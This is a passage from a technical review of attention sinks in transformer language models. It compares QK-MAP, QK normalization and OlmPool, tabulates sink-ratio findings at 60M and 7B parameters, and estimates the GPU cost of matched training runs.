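QK-MAP lowers attention to the first token by 9% to 13% relative to standard attention, so it weakens the sink without removing it. QK normalization lowers this attention slightly in the shorter texts and raises it slightly in the longer ones. This may be compatible with OlmPool's clear reduction, which appeared in texts of thousands of tokens, where the limit on scores matters more.

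Tao and colleagues also hid relevant sentences among distracting text. The relevant sentences stood out most clearly in the attention of models with QK-MAP and least clearly in models with QK normalization, which agrees with OlmPool. They call this a long-context test, but the texts had at most 600 tokens, and they measured only attention, not whether the models answered correctly.

### The 60M and 7B results side by side

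The two main studies of sinks test some of the same claims at very different model sizes. Gu and colleagues report the 60M results, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues report the 7B results. Percentages are sink ratios, which are 18.18% for the 60M baseline and 46.0% for the 7B baseline.

| Claim | 60M | 7B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinks form without a gated MLP | 14.76% with GeLU | 69.3% with GeLU | Agree |
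| Removing the gate lowers the sink ratio | Falls by 3.4 points | Rises by 23.3 points | Differ |
| Sinks survive a change of normalization | 13.54% with post-norm | 44.7% with sandwich normalization | Agree |
| A quarter of the learning rate gives fewer sinks | 2.90% | 18.6% | Agree |
| Larger heads have more sinks | No trend, sizes 96 to 768 | 11.0% to 52.1%, sizes 8 to 256 | Differ |
| Sinks form without positional encoding | 20.35% | Not tested | 60M only |
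| A key bias takes over the sink | 73.34% on the bias, none on token 1 | Not tested | 60M only |
| Unnormalized sigmoid attention removes sinks | 0.44% | Not tested | 60M, and a pair at 1B |
| A gate on each head removes most sinks | Not tested | 6.4% | 7B only |
| Sandwich normalization shrinks massive activations | Not tested | From 3,818 to 520 | 7B only |

The studies agree on which components are not needed for sinks to form, but disagree on how much a component changes the sink ratio. They may disagree about head size because they tested different ranges. The opposite effects of removing the gate are harder to explain, but OlmPool suggests two possible reasons. The size of an effect can depend on the rest of the model, and different initial weights can noticeably change a result.

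Some of the claims tested only at 60M parameters are better supported than others. Kaul and colleagues' results with GPT-2 support the finding on positional encoding, while Owen and colleagues' results with a 1B Llama model cast doubt on key biases as a remedy for massive activations.

### The cost of matched runs

Training OlmPool took about 170,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or about 6,500 hours per model, not counting early experiments and evaluation. If GPU time is proportional to parameters times tokens, one 7B run on 100 billion tokens takes roughly 4,000 GPU hours and one 60M run about 7. The 60M run probably takes longer than that, because small models tend to use GPUs less efficiently.

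At 7 GPU hours per run, a small laboratory could train a baseline and six variants with three learning rates and five seeds each. These 105 runs would take about 735 GPU hours, or four days on eight GPUs, which is less than a fifth of the GPU hours for a single 7B run. The repeated seeds would provide the error bars that both main studies lack.

Small models work well for testing whether a component is necessary for sinks, trying combinations of changes, and estimating noise. They are a poor guide to how much a component improves the loss, as the QK-normalization runs show, and nobody has shown that they can predict performance on texts of 32,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues leave open how large a model must be for such effects to appear.

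Training at several sizes is a compromise that adds little computation. The four smaller sizes in Tao and colleagues' study together took less than a fifth of the computation of their 7B models, and comparing them showed that the benefit of QK normalization was disappearing as the models grew. Bertsch and colleagues saved computation by starting the long-text training after 140 billion tokens instead of trillions.

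Researchers can now answer some questions without training new models, because Bertsch and colleagues released 38 checkpoints of each OlmPool model. Anyone who can run a 7B model can measure sink ratios and massive activations in these checkpoints. Bertsch and colleagues did not report massive activations, and measuring them could show whether QK normalization or sliding windows affect them.
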